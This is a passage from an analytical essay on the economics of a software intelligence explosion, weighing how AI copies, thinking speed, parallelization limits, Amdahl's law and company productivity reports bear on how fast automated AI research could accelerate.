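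*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a trial that randomly assigns computing budgets. This would be more direct, but the budgets would have to differ greatly. With equal weights, doubling the labour raises output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 41 percent if it is 1, and research is too irregular for anyone to measure such a small difference reliably. If a company instead cut some teams to a hundredth of their usual computing power, their output should fall to about 10 percent of normal if σ is 1 and 2 percent if it is 0.5. Few companies would do this to their best researchers, but they could try it with AI researchers, which would also be closer to the case that matters here, automated research.

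### Why a seed AI would need few experiments

Yudkowsky discussed slow experiments mostly as a problem with the physical world, such as waiting for a laboratory to deliver proteins. He expected a superior mind to plan so well that it needed few trials, and he didn't expect the AI to need many slow experiments when working on its own code.

This made sense for the kind of program he had in mind. A programmer can often tell which of two sorting routines is faster by counting their steps, and can confirm it with a test that takes a second. If an AI's intelligence consisted of routines like these, it could work out most improvements by reasoning and check them almost at once. The tests would take so little computing power that even a small computer could run all the experiments the AI needed.

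Modern AI research offers few such shortcuts. Researchers can't tell how well a model will reason by reading its training program. They have to train at least a small version and measure it, which takes chips that could have been used to test another idea.

Reasoning could still replace many trials, but it would have to be extremely reliable to reach the speeds that Yudkowsky imagined. An AI that could predict the results of nine experiments in ten, and safely skip them, could test ten times as many ideas with the same chips. To test a thousand times as many, it would have to predict 999 results in every 1,000, including the surprising ones that researchers learn most from. It might manage this if it understood how its own network produces its thoughts, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. It could then judge many changes by reading the network, much as a seed AI would read its source code.

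## What more copies and faster thinking add to research speed

An AI company can get more thinking out of its chips by making each AI worker faster or by running more workers at once. Early writers on seed AI focused mainly on speed, imagining one mind that got through years of work in hours. Automated research relies mainly on running more copies, but having a thousand times as many copies can help research far less than making each one a thousand times faster.

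Suppose a project has 100 steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Each step takes 23 hours of thinking and a one-hour test, so a researcher who never sleeps needs 100 days. A thousand such researchers also need 100 days, unless they can split up the thinking within a step. One researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast finishes in a little over four days, nearly all of it spent waiting for tests. If the tests also ran a thousand times as fast, the project would take 2.4 hours.

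Most research is less strictly sequential than this, so extra workers do help. The exponent λ in the Jones model describes how much. If a company runs N times as many copies and each thinks S times as fast, research output rises by a factor of

S × N^λ

as long as nothing else causes delay. With a λ of 0.5, 1,000 times as many copies produce about 32 times as much research, while a thousandfold rise in serial speed could produce up to 1,000 times as much.

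Many growth models omit this distinction. They multiply copies by speed to get a single quantity of research effort, then apply λ to the whole product. If λ is 0.5 and there are 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast, this method gives a factor of 30. Applying λ only to the copies gives a factor of 164.

AI 2027 estimates the effects of thinking speed and number of workers separately. It estimates that making researchers 30 times faster would speed up research by a factor of seven, while having 30 times as many would speed it up by a factor of three. These factors correspond to exponents of about 0.57 and 0.32. Faster thinking helps more than extra workers, but it speeds up research by much less than 30 times because a fast researcher still has to wait for experiments.

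Language models also write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Extra chips can therefore speed up a single worker only to a certain point, but they can easily be used to run more workers.

### How many researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce by dividing the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number it takes to do one day of a researcher's work. They put OpenAI's capacity at around 10^13 tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. So the workforce is

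10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or about 20 million researchers. A day of research might really take ten times fewer or ten times more tokens, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

These figures assume that the company stops serving customers and uses all its capacity for running models on research. They also measure work done, not the number of copies. For example, a copy that writes 100 tokens a second does a researcher's daily work in 83 minutes, or about 17 days' work every 24 hours. At that speed, about 1.2 million copies could do the work of 20 million people.

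The table shows what such a workforce would add at a company that now has 5,000 researchers, if all the extra work counts as extra copies and nothing else slows research down.

| Automated workforce | Increase in researchers | Research output if λ is 0.3 | Research output if λ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 400 times | 6 times | 20 times |
| 20 million | 4,000 times | 12 times | 63 times |
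| 200 million | 40,000 times | 24 times | 200 times |

The workforce estimates differ by a factor of 100, but the research output estimates differ by a factor of only 4 or 10, depending on the column. With the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use elsewhere, 20 million researchers would make progress about 110,000 times as fast. Their 17-month calculation avoids this implausible jump only because it starts at today's pace.

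Companies may also use far fewer AI researchers than their chips could support. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026) predicted that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. A hundredfold increase would multiply research output by 4 if λ is 0.3 and by 10 if λ is 0.5.

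The number of AI researchers could grow further as models get cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of getting a given level of performance from a language model has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If better software caused the entire fall, a fixed set of chips could run 100 times as many AI researchers after between eight months and two years. In practice it would take longer, because part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

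### The argument from a slower company

Another way to estimate the effect is to imagine having fewer or slower researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares an ordinary AI company with a much slower one, and then with an automated one that has 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast. It argues that if the slow company would be at a large disadvantage, the automated one should have a similarly large advantage. Its best guess is that the automated company would make progress about 20 times as fast.

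Multiplying copies by speed gives the automated company the equivalent of 10 million researchers, or 2,000 times as many as a company with 5,000. If research is then 20 times faster, its speed grows as the number of researchers raised to a power of about 0.4, before counting the AI researchers' higher quality.

The comparison is useful for anyone who doubts that research labour matters at all, but gaining workers need not have as large an effect as losing them. Under the formula from the previous section, with equal weights for labour and experiment compute and an elasticity of 0.5, cutting the work a company's researchers do to a fiftieth reduces its research output to about a twenty-fifth, while increasing their work 50-fold only doubles output. So someone can accept that the slow company would be nearly useless and still expect little gain from the fast one.

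### What a millionfold gain in efficiency buys

When algorithms improve, a company can use the gain to run more copies of its AI, run them faster or make them more capable. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a plausible mix for each tenfold increase in effective compute from better algorithms is three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast, and a 20-fold improvement in the AI's rank among human professionals, such as from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th best. He expects roughly the same improvement in rank from any starting point within about the top quarter of the profession.

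A millionfold gain consists of six tenfold gains, so his figures compound as follows.

| | After a tenfold gain | After a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 3 times | 729 times |
| Speed of each copy | 1.25 times | 3.8 times |
| Rank among professionals | 20 times better | 64 million times better |

No profession has enough members for the last figure to be an actual rank. If an AI already matched the world's best engineer, the figure would mean it became as good as the best engineer in a profession 64 million times as large. Nobody has tested whether the ratio holds that far beyond human ability.

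In Greenblatt's mix, a millionfold gain in efficiency raises each copy's serial speed less than fourfold, whereas Yudkowsky argued that physics would allow a mind to think a million times as fast as a human. With a λ of 0.5, the extra copies and speed together make research about 100 times as productive. Any larger gain has to come from ability, which is the hardest of the three to convert into a research speed-up.

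Greenblatt doesn't claim that this mix is the best. A company whose copies duplicated one another's work would have good reason to run fewer, faster copies. With a λ of 0.5, for example, running half as many copies at 1.5 times the speed would raise research output by 6 percent. The copies could also be fast before any of these gains. In AI 2027, they think at 30 to 60 times human speed.

### How far research can be divided

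A λ below 1 means each additional researcher adds less than the one before, but it doesn't set a maximum speed for research. In the Jones model with a λ of 0.5, a company with a million times as many researchers makes progress a thousand times as fast.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that this can't be right. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. However many of today's engineers joined its staff, they couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but they would have to build the simulator first.

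He uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever helps researchers divide up work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. The simulator is an example, and so is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, this technology determines how much research input a field can use at once:

useful research effort = the smaller of research input and the parallelization limit

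Trammell thinks this limit has rarely mattered, because researchers have been scarce. Automation could increase their number much faster than the limit rises.

He gives two reasons why AI research has such a limit. First, parts of every training run and experiment have to happen in sequence, however many chips a company has. Second, researchers need to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and fit their discoveries together. AI should find this coordination easier than people do, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore raise the limit a great deal, but only once. Raising it again would take more research, which is subject to the same limit.

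If the limit keeps up with the AI workforce, the usual growth models still hold. If it rises somewhat more slowly, progress can still accelerate indefinitely, but this takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can speed up progress but can't make it accelerate indefinitely.

A small shortfall can make a large difference. The table shows how the limit changes the calculation by Chan and colleagues in which progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months. It assumes that the limit applies from the start and grows as a fixed power of software quality.

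| Rise in the limit when software quality doubles | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 2 times or more | 17 months |
| 1.87 times | 25 months |
| 1.74 times | 55 months |
| 1.65 times or less | Never |

Existing estimates of r, the returns to research effort, can't show which row is right because they come from a period when researchers were scarce. Trammell concludes that, with a fixed stock of chips, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

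He hasn't measured how fast the limit rises, and he says hardly anyone has studied the question. His argument is a good reason to distrust precise dates from models in which labour grows without limit, but it doesn't show that the true dates are later. He also lists benefits of automation that don't depend on the number of researchers. AI researchers could develop better research taste, and they wouldn't leave to start rival companies. Developers might eventually make their thinking more varied than a human team's, although copies of today's models have very similar blind spots.

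### Small tests of AI teams

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) includes an example of AI workers duplicating one another's work. Three workers were trying to improve a program that reads XML files. A coordinating AI proposed a different task for each, but the experimenters withheld these instructions from the workers. All three wrote code for the same feature, and none improved the program's score.

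Coordination helped in the tests reported in *AReaL-RSI* (2026), where AI agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. Agents with specialised roles and shared experience produced programs that took 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time to run than those from agents working independently, and 1.3 to 33.9 percent less than those from agents that shared experience but had no special roles. Both advantages appeared in all seven comparisons, but the largest made the programs only about 1.5 times as fast. The teams were small and the tasks narrow, so the results are weak evidence about a workforce of millions.

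Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. He suggests the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants have made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR has tested six AI models on this problem, each working independently with a budget of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

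METR estimates that human contestants need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to gain 1 percent in speed. At that rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4 percent, so a small gain from the models may not be far below what people would achieve for the same money. The models also started from a version that people had already improved about 77 times. The test didn't vary the number of agents working together, so it doesn't measure how much a larger team would add.

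### When people still do some of the work

Critics of AI 2027 used Amdahl's law to argue that any work AI can't speed up would limit the pace of research as a whole. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) gives the law for programs that run on many processors, and the same formula works for a research project. Suppose AI takes over a share f of the working time in a research project and does that part s times as fast, while everything else continues at its old pace. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

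1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s increases, the overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − f). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design with an invented example. If writing a candidate design takes 20 percent of a project's time, a tool that writes it 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast.

| Share of the work automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
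|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 9.9 times | 91 times | 1,000 times |

Once AI does 90 percent of the work, automating most of the remaining tenth matters far more than making the AI faster still.

The calculation holds only if the remaining work continues at its old pace and the company needs all of it. A company could move its human researchers to the tasks that AI can't do. It could also have AI do more of what it does well to make up for a shortage of other work, such as running extra analyses so that a manager has fewer difficult judgements to make. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks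 are.

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation, includes this kind of substitution in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model, unlimited AI labour can multiply research effort by at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ is how easily one kind of research task can replace another. In the previous section, σ compared labour with computing power. If α is 90 percent and σ is close to zero, the maximum speedup is tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. With the σ of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, the maximum is about 370-fold.

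That maximum requires unlimited AI labour. In the same formula, AI labour worth 1,000 times the human staff multiplies research effort by about 210. Research effort also has diminishing returns. With a λ of 0.5, even the full 370-fold increase would make progress only about 19 times as fast.

Tadepalli assumes that the share of tasks only humans can do keeps shrinking as AI improves but never reaches zero. Progress can then accelerate without full automation, but only if that share shrinks quickly enough and AI labour gains efficiency quickly enough. The return on each process must be above 1. He estimates returns of 3.45 for the shrinking human share and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error that include values below 1 for both. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49 percent of his simulations. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of them, so the tasks only humans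 can do look like the smaller obstacle.

That conclusion depends on how he measures the human share. He combines METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with an assumption about how many research tasks there are of each length. But some tasks may stay with people for reasons other than length. For example, an executive might insist on approving every large training run, no matter how well AI could make the decision.

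AI might also be good at improving only some of the algorithms that a model needs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight other economists describe the "growth spurts" this could cause. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a company's computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. The company would still need about half as much computing power as before to do the same work. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

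### What AI companies report

The available figures show AI doing a rapidly growing share of the work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff once copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their text editors, and later used agents that could write whole files. All the figures in the table come from the companies' own reports or from people's estimates of their own productivity.

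| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | Low single digits to over 80% | January 2025 to May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% to 26% | March to August 2026 |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many lines | 2024 to second quarter of 2026 |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power that runs AI for internal coding | 100 times as large | Six months to July 2026 |
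| Productivity gain in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times | 2026 |
| Productivity gain in METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | 2026 |

The first two rows come from Chan and colleagues, and the others from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. An engineer who merges eight times as many lines of code hasn't necessarily made eight times as many discoveries, since AI may write longer code or do work that nobody would have bothered with before. The 100-fold rise at OpenAI also started from a share of at most 1 percent, since a share can't exceed 100 percent.

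By Amdahl's law, if AI did that 26 percent of Anthropic's work instantly and everything else continued at its old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people still lead, or smaller, because people have to check the results and wait for experiments. The change in the percentage over five months is more impressive than its current level. At 90 percent, the same calculation would allow a tenfold gain.

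Chan and colleagues say the best AI systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, citing OpenAI's September 2026 report on research acceleration among other sources. In 2023, the best systems could complete only tasks that took experts seconds. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and systems that do well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive at work.

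### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham's team uses the reported productivity gains to estimate whether AI progress could now accelerate without more staff or computing power. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities by about 0.065 points. The team estimates that each point has made AI research about 9 percent more productive since coding agents appeared. The original gain therefore adds nearly 0.6 percent to research effort, which eventually produces a further 0.6 percent gain in efficiency.

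Each round brings less than the one before, so the loop doesn't yet sustain itself. A self-sustaining loop would require each point on the index to make research at least 15 percent more productive. The team adds that the effect has been growing recently and could pass this threshold soon.

A feedback loop below the threshold can still matter a lot. If each round brings 0.585 times the gain of the round before, the total is about 2.4 times the original gain. At its present strength, the feedback could eventually more than double the effect of improvements from adding staff and chips.

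The 15 percent threshold is quite uncertain because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples. The team also lists an estimate that all software improvements together make AI ten times as efficient each year. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself. If research effort has more than tripled each year, as OpenAI's rapid increase in AI coding might suggest, the threshold would be higher.

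The 9 percent figure is also doubtful because it relies on self-reported productivity. The team suggests an alternative based on spending, which multiplies the share of the research budget that pays for running AI researchers by an estimate, between 0.15 and 0.3, of how much a gain in ability is worth compared with more copies. Anthropic's estimate that AI research used 12 percent of its R&D computing power implies that the share of its whole research budget is below 12 percent. By this method, each point on the index therefore makes research less than 4 percent more productive. For a gain of 15 percent per point, running AI researchers would have to take up at least half of the budget. But the method assumes that companies already spend their money in the most productive way, which is unlikely when the technology changes so quickly.

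In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. They are least sure how much more research a better model produces. The paper proposes measuring this with a randomised trial that could give some researchers a more capable model than others and compare how much each group achieves.
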